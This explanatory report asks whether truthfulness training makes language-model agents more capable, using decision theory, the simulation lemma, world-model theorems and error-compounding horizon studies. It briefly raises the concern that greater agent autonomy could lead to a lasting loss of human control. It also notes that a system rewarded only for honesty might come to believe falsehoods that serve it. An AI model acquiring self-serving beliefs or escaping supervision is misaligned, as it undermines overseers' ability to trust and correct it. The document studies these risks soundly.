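# Does making an AI model more truthful make it a more capable agent, and does that matter for safety?

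## What do truthfulness and agentic capability mean here?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a text, which also lets it answer questions. Developers make an AI agent by giving such a model tools (a command line, a browser, a file system) and letting it work towards a goal over many steps, reading the result of each step before it takes the next. Researchers usually count teaching a language model to say fewer false things as safety work. One hypothesis is that this work also produces better agents, because an agent plans from what it takes to be true, and that better agents could do more damage once people leave them to run for longer. How plausible this is depends a good deal on what "truthful" and "better agent" mean.

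*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the log of a run that went wrong because the agent held a false belief. OpenAI's model GPT-5 had to build a small website inside a code repository. At step 2 it issued a command to find the repository and move into it, and the command printed nothing. On a command line, no output often means success, so the agent carried on as though it were inside the repository, but it was still outside. It wrote every page to the wrong directory, and no error appeared until step 23, when it tried to add the finished site to the repository and the version-control program reported that there was no repository there. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of hallucination in agents, describes a similar case. A coding agent ran a script to check its bug fix, saw some non-zero rows in the output, took them as proof that the fix worked, and submitted it.

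Each agent acted on a false belief, but neither lied to anyone. Truthfulness is a property of what a model says, and a model that says fewer false things may not act on fewer false beliefs.

### Statements, beliefs and the world

Truthfulness is how rarely a model's statements are false, whatever the model itself believes. Honesty is whether its statements match its own beliefs, true or not. The distinction comes from Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who add a property that they call being "undeluded", which concerns beliefs alone. In their notation, for every statement S:

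- Truthful: states(S) ⇒ true(S)
- Honest: states(S) ⇒ believes(S)
- Undeluded: believes(S) ⇒ true(S)

A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. But a truthful system need not be either. *Truthful and honest AI*, a call for research proposals by Evans, gives the example of a model that believes the Earth is flat. The model is honest but untruthful if it says so, and truthful but dishonest if it says the Earth is round because that answer does better in science quizzes. Its false belief would still make it a poor navigator, so truthful statements do not guarantee capable action. Honesty, truthfulness and freedom from delusion are ideals that systems meet to varying degrees in practice. A system with no beliefs that makes no statements satisfies all three perfectly, so truthfulness by itself does not imply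 knowledge.

What it means for a language model to believe something is disputed. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a working definition in which a model's belief is the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. This definition works for question answering, but less well for the agent in the wrong directory, because nobody asked it where it was. Evans and colleagues suggest ascribing to a system the beliefs that predict its behaviour where it acts competently, which suits agents better.

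Authors use these terms differently. Ren and colleagues use "accuracy" for how well beliefs match the truth, which is close to being undeluded. Most benchmarks use it for the share of questions answered correctly, as this report does below. *Alignment for Honesty* counts admitting ignorance as part of honesty, so a model that guesses is dishonest by its definition. Under the narrower definition of honesty, guessing is a failure of calibration.

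### How to score a model that may decline to answer

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Abstention is declining to answer, or saying "I don't know", instead of guessing. Calibration is how well a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the claims that a well-calibrated model makes with 70% confidence are true.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark of factual questions, turn these ideas into numbers. Let c be the number of correct answers, i the number of incorrect ones, a the number of abstentions, and p the number of partially correct answers (a model that gives "25" where the question asked for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8). Then:

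- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index gives +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, then averages these scores and scales the average to run from −100 to 100. Suppose two models are asked the same 100 questions and no answer is partially correct.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Index |
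|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 50/50 = 100% | 0 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 | 50 | 40% | 10/60 ≈ 17% | 30 |

Model A is more accurate than Model B but does worse on every other measure. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model failed to get right, including those where it abstained. This differs from the share of a model's answers that are false, which is 50% for Model A and 20% for Model B. Because Model A never abstains, its hallucination rate is 100% regardless of its accuracy.

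If Model B had also guessed on the 50 questions it skipped and got 10 of them right, it would have finished with 50 right and 50 wrong, the same as Model A. So the two models may know the same things, and Model B may be more truthful only because it can tell which of its answers to withhold. A model's measured truthfulness can therefore increase a lot without the model gaining any new true beliefs.

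The index also determines when a model should answer. If the model has probability q of being right, an answer earns q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, which is better than abstaining only when q is above one half. If a wrong answer loses k points instead of one, the threshold rises to k / (1 + k), so with a nine-point penalty the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. Model B, whose answers are right 80% of the time, would do better to abstain on every question once the penalty exceeds four points. The penalty for an error is rarely that large on a quiz, but it may be for a command that deletes files.

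### Why truthfulness is a mixture

A model can state a falsehood because it believes the falsehood, because it has no settled belief and guesses as if it knew, or because it believes the truth and says something else. More knowledge corrects false beliefs, better calibration keeps the model from presenting guesses as knowledge, and honesty keeps it from lying. A truthfulness score counts false statements regardless of their cause.

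Evans and colleagues' own definitions show the mixing. Their broad truthfulness explicitly requires a system to be calibrated and open about the limits of its knowledge, and not to lie or mislead people with true statements. Their narrow truthfulness, the sense they use by default, requires only that a system avoid stating falsehoods, which it can always do by staying silent. Calibration still matters under the narrow definition, because nobody can check statements against falsehoods that nobody has yet recognised. The standard must therefore forbid statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and a claim that is more than 50% likely to be true may still fail if its wording suggests far more confidence than it deserves.

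Researchers disagree about which of these targets safety work should pursue. Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty, partly because an outsider can check a statement against the world more easily than against a model's beliefs, and partly because a system rewarded only for honesty could still say something false that benefits it, by coming to believe it. Hendrycks and Woodside, in their *Pragmatic AI Safety* series, prefer honesty. They describe truthful AI as usually "a combination of vanilla accuracy, calibration, and honesty goals", and they hold that optimising accuracy is the same as optimising general capability. They call a gain in general capability that is a side effect of safety research a capabilities externality. If they are right, part of truthfulness work is capability work by definition, though whether that part makes models better agents is a separate question.

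### Skill, permission and the length of a task

A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines the term slightly more broadly, as any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu compares it with the policy, the rule an agent uses to choose its next action. The policy π(a_t | h_t, g) gives the probability of each action a at time t, given the agent's task g and the history h of its actions and observations so far. The world model predicts what the agent will observe if it takes a given action.

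In the case of the misplaced website, the history contained a command and a blank line. The agent inferred the wrong state of the world from them and chose actions that would have suited that state. Its ability to write web pages had no bearing on the mistake. Inferring the state and choosing actions are not sharply separate, though. Zhu points out that a policy can absorb much about its environment without an explicit world model, and that a language model may pick up an implicit one from text, which is full of descriptions of actions and their results.

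Agentic capability is skill at reaching goals through many steps of planning, using tools and correcting mistakes. The definition includes correcting mistakes because an agent that is wrong about which directory it is in loses very little progress if it notices at step 3 and checks.

The usual measure of this skill is the time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR timed human experts on a set of tasks and ran models on the same tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to a model's success rate against human completion time, and the horizon is the time at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it runs for two hours. The 80% horizon, read off the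 same curve, is shorter. The measure is rough. In a note on its limitations, METR (2026) puts the historical error bars at about a factor of two in each direction and warns that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work.

Autonomy is how long and how freely a system acts without human checks, and it depends on what people permit as well as on skill. If one copy of a model needs a programmer's approval for every command and another works overnight with full access to the file system, the two have the same agentic capability but very different autonomy. People can permit more than an agent's skill justifies. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* records a user's report from July 2025 that Google's coding agent failed to create a directory, proceeded as if the directory existed, and overwrote all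 but one of his files with a series of moves. People can also permit less than an agent is able to do. Few employers would hand over a job to an agent that fails half the time, and *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives the 50% success rate as part of the reason that many real tasks well inside the measured horizon remain unautomated.

### The hypothesis, and three ways to read it

With these terms in hand, the hypothesis comes apart into three claims:

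1. Gains in truthfulness improve the beliefs on which an agent's plans rest.
2. Better beliefs allow an agent to act for longer without supervision.
3. Longer unsupervised action raises the risk of catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

The argument needs all of these claims. Models A and B already cast some doubt on the claim about beliefs. A gain in knowledge clearly improves the beliefs behind a plan, but a gain in honesty doesn't change them, and a gain in abstention helps only if the agent does something useful with its doubt, such as running a check. The claim about supervision uses "allow" ambiguously. The agent may become able to finish longer tasks, or people may come to trust it with them, and either could happen without the other. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*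 (2026) lists both the increasing deployment and the increasing capabilities of autonomous agents among the past year's key developments in AI risk. That is a reason to take the claim about catastrophe seriously, but it doesn't settle whether greater truthfulness raises or lowers the risk, since an agent with fewer false beliefs also has fewer accidents.

If more truthful models turn out to be better agents, there are at least three possible explanations, and a developer should respond differently to each.

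The hypothesis is that truthfulness causes an agent to be more capable. If this is true, correcting a model's false beliefs and changing nothing else should make it complete more tasks, especially tasks that depend on those beliefs, and giving it false beliefs should make it complete fewer. Any research that makes a model more truthful by correcting its beliefs would then have a capabilities externality, whatever method it used.

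Or truthfulness and agentic capability may both result from general capability. Larger models with more training answer more factual questions correctly and also write better code. Evans and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote, where they say that truth goes to some degree with a system's ability to select its statements strategically, because true information is often useful. If general capability is the common cause, the association should shrink towards zero among models of equal general capability, and changing truthfulness alone should have little effect on agentic skill. Accuracy should also track agentic skill more closely than honesty or the hallucination rate does, since a very capable model can still present guesses as fact. Truthfulness research would then contribute little to making models better agents, and anyone worried about agents should look at whatever drives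 general capability.

The remaining possibility is that the same training method improves both truthfulness and agentic capability. Evans's list of promising ways to make models truthful includes retrieval of information from outside sources and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and receives a reward for good results. A model that learns to look things up before it answers, such as OpenAI's WebGPT, which learned to use a web browser, has learned to use a tool over several steps. It would have learned this even if its answers had become no truer. If this reading is right, gains in agentic capability should depend on the training method rather than the truthfulness score. Two models could gain equally in truthfulness, one by practising with a search engine and the other through fine-tuning on carefully checked texts, but only the first would become a better agent. A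 developer who wanted truthfulness without agentic capability could then choose a method like the second. On the causal reading, no choice of method would avoid any gain in capability that comes from truer beliefs.

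## Why would truer beliefs lead to better plans?

If truer beliefs cause better plans, some mechanism must link a change in an agent's beliefs to a change in how well it does. Decision theory provides one, which a small example can show.

Suppose an agent cleaning up a server believes that a folder is safe to delete. Deleting it gains 10 points if the belief is right and loses 30 if it is wrong. The agent can instead ask a human, who always knows the answer, but asking takes up the human's time, so it is worth only 2 points either way. If p is the probability that the belief is right, deleting is worth 10p − 30(1 − p) = 40p − 30 points on average, which exceeds 2 only when p is above 80%.

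At 75% reliability, deleting earns 0 points on average, so the agent should ask and get 2 points. At 90%, deleting earns 6 points on average, so the agent should delete without asking. The rise in reliability triples the agent's average score and removes the human from the decision. An equal rise from 60% to 75% would add nothing, because the agent should ask in both cases. As in the quiz, a heavier penalty raises the threshold. If a wrong deletion lost the agent 300 points, it would have to be more than 97% sure before deleting.

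Over 100 such decisions, the agent that always asks makes no mistakes, while the agent that is right 90% of the time deletes ten folders it should have kept. The second agent still scores higher, 600 points to 200, because asking uses the human's time, which lowers the score. So truer beliefs can make an agent more useful while also increasing the number of mistakes it makes unsupervised.

### Knowing how reliable one is

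The agent can apply the 80% rule only if it knows p. Suppose it is right 75% of the time but believes it is right 90% of the time. It deletes the folder expecting 6 points but averages 0, which is worse than asking. An agent that is right 90% of the time but believes it is right only 75% of the time asks every time and gives up 4 points per decision, so it gains nothing from its greater accuracy until its confidence rises to match.

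Calibration matters here, but it isn't quite enough on its own. Suppose the agent is right about 95% of the folders it created and 55% of the folders other people created, and it meets equal numbers of each. Overall, it is right 75% of the time. If it reports 75% confidence for every folder, it is perfectly calibrated, but it always asks and scores 2 points. If it can tell the two kinds apart, it deletes its own folders, averaging 8 points, and asks about the others, scoring 2, for an overall average of 5. Its beliefs about the folders are no truer than before, but it has gained three of the four points it would have gained from being right 90% of the time. Model B had the same advantage over Model A in the quiz.

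### Free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general result in 1967, that free information never lowers the expected utility of an ideal agent. Expected utility is the average payoff of an act, weighted by the probabilities the agent itself assigns. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

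Skyrms sets out the proof in *The Value of Knowledge*. An agent must choose one of several acts A_j without knowing which state K_i the world is in. It can choose at once or first run a free experiment with possible results e_k. U(A_j, K_i) is the payoff of act A_j in state K_i.

- Choosing at once is worth: max_j Σ_i Pr(K_i) U(A_j, K_i)
- Looking first is worth: Σ_k Pr(e_k) max_j Σ_i Pr(K_i | e_k) U(A_j, K_i)

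An agent that sees the experiment's result before acting can choose the best act for each possible result, instead of one act for all of them. It could still choose the same act every time, so it can't expect to do worse than if it had acted without looking. It expects to do better if at least one possible result would change its choice.

The agent with 75% reliability would do better with a free test that passes 90% of safe folders and 30% of unsafe ones. A pass raises the probability that the folder is safe to 90%, and a failure lowers it to 30%, so the agent deletes after a pass and asks after a failure. The test passes three times in four, so this plan is worth 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2 = 5 points, against 2 without the test. A weaker test that passes 80% of safe folders and 70% of unsafe ones would move the probability only to 77% or 67%. The agent would ask in either case, so the weaker test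 would add no points.

The guarantee applies to the average score the agent can expect before it sees the test result. In 7.5% of cases, an unsafe folder passes the better test, and the agent deletes it and loses 30 points when it would otherwise have asked. In those cases, seeing the result leaves the agent worse off, even though the result was genuine and the agent got it without using any points.

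The proof also assumes, as Skyrms makes explicit, that looking at something does not change it. His counterexample comes from an Abbott and Costello film, in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. The agent must also be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly on the result and then choose the best act. Language models can fail to do this. The coding agent in *MIRAGE-Bench* that misread the output of its own check drew the wrong conclusion from free evidence. For an agent like that, more information may have no effect or do harm.

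The theorem also has exceptions for some kinds of problems and agents. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that the theorem requires acts and states to be independent, and that its guarantee breaks down in games, where other parties may respond to what the agent does. *Can free evidence be bad* shows that the theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, given the plausible existing decision theories for such agents. This exception may matter for language models, since it isn't clear that a model has one definite probability for each claim. Skyrms shows that the theorem also fails for agents that treat their own acts as evidence about the world. Such an agent may refuse a free look inside a box because it foresees that after looking it will make a choice that is evidence of bad contents.

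The theorem is still robust in ordinary cases. Skyrms reports that it holds even when the evidence is uncertain, as long as the agent regards the coming change in its beliefs as genuine learning. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves a version for agents that act over many steps. It shows that giving an agent additional observations on which to base its next action never lowers the expected value of the best action. In the case of the misplaced website, printing the current directory would have taken almost no effort and could have changed every later step.

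The main gap in the theorem's support for the hypothesis is that it measures expected utility by the agent's own probabilities. An overconfident agent may get much less from its plans than it expects, and the theorem doesn't quantify the difference.

### Planning with a wrong model

The simulation lemma quantifies how errors in an agent's beliefs can affect its plans. It comes from model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a model of its environment and plans with it. Kearns and Singh introduced the lemma in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the lemma with its constants and then improve it.

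At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action and receives a reward between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. The agent's model has the same states and actions but may have the rewards and probabilities wrong. For any policy, the lemma states that

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R / (1 − γ) + γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

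where:

- V is the total reward that the policy earns on average in the real environment, and V̂ is the total that the model predicts. Both totals count a reward t steps away at γ^t of its face value.
- γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) serves as the planning horizon in steps, and is also the largest total reward possible.
- ε_R is the largest error in the model's prediction of a single step's reward.
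- ε_T is the largest error in its probabilities for the next state, added up over all possible next states. If the model moves 1% of the probability from the right state to a wrong one, ε_T is 0.02, because both states are off by 0.01.

Errors in predicting rewards grow in proportion to the number of steps planned ahead, but errors in predicting what happens next grow with the square of that number, because one wrong prediction can throw off every step after it. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore treats errors about rewards as the less severe of the two.

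The original bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. It lets the model misplace a fresh 1% of the probability at every step until the total passes 100%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr instead track how far the real and the predicted distributions over states still overlap. At least 99% of the overlap survives each step, which leads to a smaller bound:

|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) / (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

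They also show that no smaller bound is possible, by constructing a case that reaches it. The real environment gives 1 point per step forever, but the model assigns each step a small chance of reaching a dead end that gives no points. If that chance is 1% and the planning horizon is 100 steps, the model predicts about 50 points when the environment gives 100.

An agent wants to know how much it will lose by planning with the model, which is a slightly different quantity. Two things can go wrong. The model may undervalue the best plan, and it may overvalue the plan that the agent picks instead. Each error is at most the bound, so the loss is at most twice the bound. Here are the figures for a model with perfect knowledge of rewards (ε_R = 0) that misplaces 1% of the probability per step (ε_T = 0.02):

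| Planning horizon | Largest possible reward | Original bound | Tight bound | Most that planning can lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| 100 steps (γ = 0.99) | 100 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 1,000 steps (γ = 0.999) | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 | no guarantee |

With the same small error at each step, an agent that plans 10 steps ahead loses at most 17% of the largest possible reward, while one that plans 100 steps ahead could lose nearly all of it. To limit the 100-step loss to about 18%, the model can misplace only 0.1% of the probability per step. An agent that plans ten times as far ahead therefore needs a model with about a tenth of the error to keep its maximum loss about the same. This is probably the best theoretical support for the hypothesis, because it ties the accuracy of an agent's beliefs to how far ahead it can safely plan.

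But the support is limited, because the lemma only bounds the worst case. A smaller error lowers the most an agent can lose, but not necessarily what it actually loses, and an agent with a poor model may still choose the best plan. The calculation also keeps the model fixed, whereas a working agent can correct its beliefs as it observes more, and this affects how errors accumulate over a long task. Finally, the calculation assumes that the agent finds the best plan its model allows.

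### What broad competence requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, argue in the opposite direction, from performance to beliefs. They prove that if an agent is good at reaching many different goals, its choices must contain an accurate model of its environment, however it makes those choices.

The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and the agent has at least two actions. It can reach every state from every other, and the probability that a given action leads from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent chooses each action based on the goal and the history so far.

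The condition on its competence is a regret bound, which compares the agent with the best possible one. For every goal of depth n or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable probability. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time on a goal that a perfect agent would reach 50% of the time. Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, and P̂ the estimate that an observer can recover from the agent's choices. Then, for n greater than 1,

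|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition that happens half the time (P = 0.5), an agent that achieves 90% of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.1) gives an estimate within 0.24 of the true probability if it can manage goals of depth 11, and within 0.075 if it can manage depth 101. At depth 101, an agent with only half the best possible success rate (δ = 0.5) still gives an estimate within 0.10. So an agent that is even moderately good at very long tasks must encode a good deal about how its environment works.

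The observer recovers the estimate by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's grip on a cup holds 70% of the time, and the observer wants to learn this figure from the robot's behaviour alone. The observer sets a goal that the robot can meet in two ways. It can press a red button and then, in 100 attempts, grip the cup successfully at most k times. Or it can press a blue button and then succeed more than k times. The first button press reveals which bet the robot prefers. When k is 20, a competent robot presses blue, since it will almost certainly succeed more than 20 times. When k is 90, it presses red. The observer raises k from zero, notes the value at which the robot switches from blue to red, and divides that value by 100 to get the estimate. A perfect agent switches at about 70. A less competent robot may switch further from 70, which is why the bound depends on δ.

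The bound is weak for rare events. If an action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping a disk, then with δ = 0.1 and depth 101 the bound permits an error of about 0.005, five times the probability of the accident. An agent could meet the regret condition while treating the accident as impossible. Richens and colleagues note more generally that agents that have limited horizons or sometimes fail need to learn only the more common transitions. This is a problem for safety because an agent can be very competent by this standard and still be wrong about the events that matter most.

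The procedure was also tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration. At depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals and so violated the regret condition. But because the agents already planned with a learned model of the environment, the experiment shows only that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices. It doesn't test whether agents built in other ways acquire one.

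The result does not hold for agents that look only one step ahead, which may have a world model but can be optimal without one. If a goal concerns only what happens immediately after the next action, an agent can be optimal by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove this with an environment in which every action has the same effects. Any choice is then optimal, whatever the probabilities of those effects, so the probabilities cannot be inferred from the agent's choices.

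The theorem proves that broad competence over many steps requires a world model, not that a better world model makes a better agent. A poor model limits how competent an agent can be, and improving the model raises that limit. Whether the agent then does any better depends on what was holding it back. Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn a world model and still fail the regret condition because it plans badly. They also note that the theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a model, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan.

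The theorem also suggests that causation could run the other way, from agency to truthfulness. If developers train a system to reach many long-range goals, it will have to acquire a more accurate model of its environment, and some of that accuracy might show up in what it says. More truthful models would then be better agents, but only because they had been trained for agency, and correcting their beliefs by other means might add little to their capability.

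### Truths that do not help

All three results concern beliefs about the agent's own environment and the effects of its actions, whereas a truthfulness score covers whatever questions the benchmark contains. Suppose the agent tidying the server holds 100 beliefs about the machine, and only one of them, whether a recent backup exists, determines whether deleting the folder is safe. An agent that is wrong only about the backup scores 99% on a test of those beliefs and may lose 30 points, while one that is right only about the backup scores 1% and chooses correctly.

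Grimm and colleagues (2020) introduced the term value equivalence for the idea behind this example. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and ways of valuing outcomes, if calculations of value give the same results in both, even if the models differ in other respects. An agent can therefore plan as well with a crude model as with a true one if the two are value equivalent. Zhu makes the related point that world models in general need to capture only what is useful for prediction and decisions. Good's theorem already covered the simplest case, in which a test has no value because it could not change the agent's choice.

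Developers usually train a model to predict as accurately as possible and then hope that it will be good for planning. Lambert and colleagues (2020) called the gap between these two aims objective mismatch. A model has limited capacity, and training that rewards accuracy everywhere may use it on details that no decision depends on. Some versions of the simulation lemma partly account for this. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives one that averages the model's error over only the situations that the model predicts the policy would meet. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvement has to come from changing what the model learns to predict, not from better analysis of the bound, because Lobel and Parr have shown that the bound's dependence on the horizon is tight.

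Recall of trivia is the extreme case. A language model that learns the results of a thousand more football matches will do better on a football quiz but will be no better at finding its way around a code repository. The objection is weaker for agents with very general tasks, because nobody can list in advance which facts they will need. Richens and colleagues show that the range and depth of an agent's goals determine how much it has to know. Even so, an agent most needs to know its present situation, such as which directory it is in and whether the last command worked, and a quiz about the wider world does not measure that.

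True beliefs alone also don't produce plans. An encyclopedia contains many truths but pursues no goals, and a system that only predicts could be similar. Even an agent with goals needs a way to search for actions that achieve them. Someone who has just learned the rules of chess knows exactly what every legal move does to the board. In the terms of the simulation lemma, both kinds of error are zero for any sequence of moves the beginner imagines. The beginner still loses to a strong player, who knows the same rules but is much better at finding good moves.

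Correcting an agent's beliefs should therefore help most where false beliefs cause it to fail, and hardly at all where it fails because it searches badly. If an experiment gives language agents better world models and they do not improve, their beliefs may already have been good enough, or they may have been unable to use better ones.

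## How does a lower error rate lengthen the tasks a model can finish?

The simulation lemma bounds how much an agent can lose by planning with a wrong model. A simpler calculation estimates how far an agent usually gets before something goes wrong. Suppose that a task has n steps, that the agent gets each step right with probability p, and that a single mistake ruins the task. If the steps are independent, so that success at one makes success at the next neither more nor less likely, the agent finishes with probability pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this for the number of steps H at which the success rate has fallen to s:

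H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the horizon. With s at 50%, for example, an agent that errs on 2% of steps has a horizon of about 34 steps, and one that errs on 1% has about 69.

The same gain in accuracy lengthens the horizon much more when an agent is already reliable. Going from 90% to 91% accuracy per step adds less than one step, while going from 98% to 99% adds about 35. Sinha and colleagues conclude that slow progress on short tests can hide rapid progress on long tasks. The horizon is much shorter when the agent has to succeed more often. By the same formula, the agent with a 2% error rate can manage only 11 steps if it has to succeed 80% of the time, and not even one if it has to succeed 99% of the time.

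This is the most favourable case for the hypothesis. If truer beliefs cut an agent's error rate from 2% of steps to 1%, the agent could finish tasks twice as long.

### Catching mistakes

The formula assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it still errs on 2% of steps but notices and repairs three quarters of its mistakes before they do any harm, only 0.5% of steps leave a lasting error, and the horizon rises to about 138 steps.

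| Mistakes per 100 steps | Catches none | Catches 75% | Catches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 34 steps | 138 steps | 346 steps |
| 1 | 69 steps | 277 steps | 693 steps |

An agent that catches and fixes three quarters of its mistakes can finish tasks twice as long as it could if it made half as many mistakes and fixed none. These figures overstate the benefit of catching mistakes, because checking takes time and an agent can't undo some mistakes, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

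Truthfulness could affect both how many mistakes an agent makes and what share of them it catches. Knowledge prevents mistakes, and calibration helps an agent catch them if it checks whatever it is unsure about. But an agent has no reason to check a false belief it is confident in. A mistyped command usually produces an error message at once, whereas the agent that built its website in the wrong directory worked for 21 steps before it saw one.

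This difference greatly affects how much correcting false beliefs helps. Suppose that false beliefs cause a quarter of an agent's mistakes (0.5% of steps) and that slips cause the rest (1.5% of steps). If the agent catches nothing, removing every false belief raises its horizon from 34 steps to only 46. If it catches 90% of its slips but none of its false beliefs, removing the false beliefs raises the horizon from 106 steps to 462. The hypothesis therefore depends on the share of an agent's *uncaught* mistakes that come from false beliefs, which could be far larger than their share of all mistakes.

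### Do agents follow the formula?

Sinha and colleagues tested the formula on a task that is easy even for small models. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The dictionary supplied all the knowledge the model needed, and the sequence of words supplied the plan.

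Five of the seven models in the main experiment got the first turn right almost every time, but the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, so the steps were not independent.

To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors a model's history contained, the more it made. The largest models stayed almost perfect when the history was entirely correct, but they too got worse as the errors increased. Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong, which suggests that training can prevent it. When the researchers asked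 for many additions in a single turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 at an accuracy of at least 80%, against 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. By the formula, GPT-5 was making about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested the shape of the decline more directly, with nine mostly older or smaller models and 10,664 runs. In three of the four kinds of task, the model received a sequence of operations, such as changes to account balances or edits to a string of letters. In the fourth, it followed a hidden chain by calling a tool to reveal each link. Mittal compared three curves for each of the 36 combinations of model and task, and the geometric curve pⁿ fitted best in 28.

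A constant error rate per step is still only an approximation. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of the long runs to 44% in the last third. On the hidden chain, Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8, and 13% of the time at 16. With a constant error rate, 87% success at 8 steps would mean 76% at 16.

Mittal's projections to longer tasks are harder to trust. The paper reports a mean reliability of 0.61 per step and projects a success rate of 42% on tasks of 8 steps, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%. The 42% could be an average of the success rates of easy and hard combinations, but then it would not describe any particular agent.

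Results on more realistic tasks are less tidy. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten open models in 23,392 runs on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need. With a standard agent set-up, the average success rate fell from 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes to 52.1% on tasks of two hours or more.

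Eight of the ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested did better on longer tasks than the geometric law predicts, if, as they assume, a task of 30 to 120 minutes has about four times as many steps as a short one. Mistral Small, for example, succeeded on 73.7% of short tasks, so the law predicts 30% on the longer ones, but it achieved 62.6%. Khanal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that success falls faster than the law predicts, and they illustrate this with two models.

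The time a task takes a person may be a poor guide to the number of steps it involves. Document-processing tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score for partly completed work fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing.

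In the study, a low error rate on short tasks was also a good but imperfect guide to success on long ones. The same four models led at both lengths, and the rank correlation between the two sets of success rates was about 0.8. But GLM-4.5 Air fell from first on the shortest tasks, with a 94.9% success rate, to fourth on the longest, with 66.7%. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B were almost level on the shortest tasks, at 75.8% and 74.7%, but Llama led by 20 percentage points on the longest.

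The formula can also fail because a few steps may decide the outcome. If a task of 100 steps contains three hard choices, and the agent makes each one correctly 80% of the time, it will succeed about half the time even if it makes no mistakes on the other 97. The share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it had completed even the first part of the task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to errors causing further errors. But a gradual accumulation of errors would not stop so many runs at the start, and the longest tasks may just have harder beginnings.

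### Does the failure rate change during a task?

METR's data provide another test, with stronger models and longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. This is the same formula with human minutes in place of steps. It gives each agent a half-life equal to its 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a task has a 25% chance of finishing one that is twice as long.

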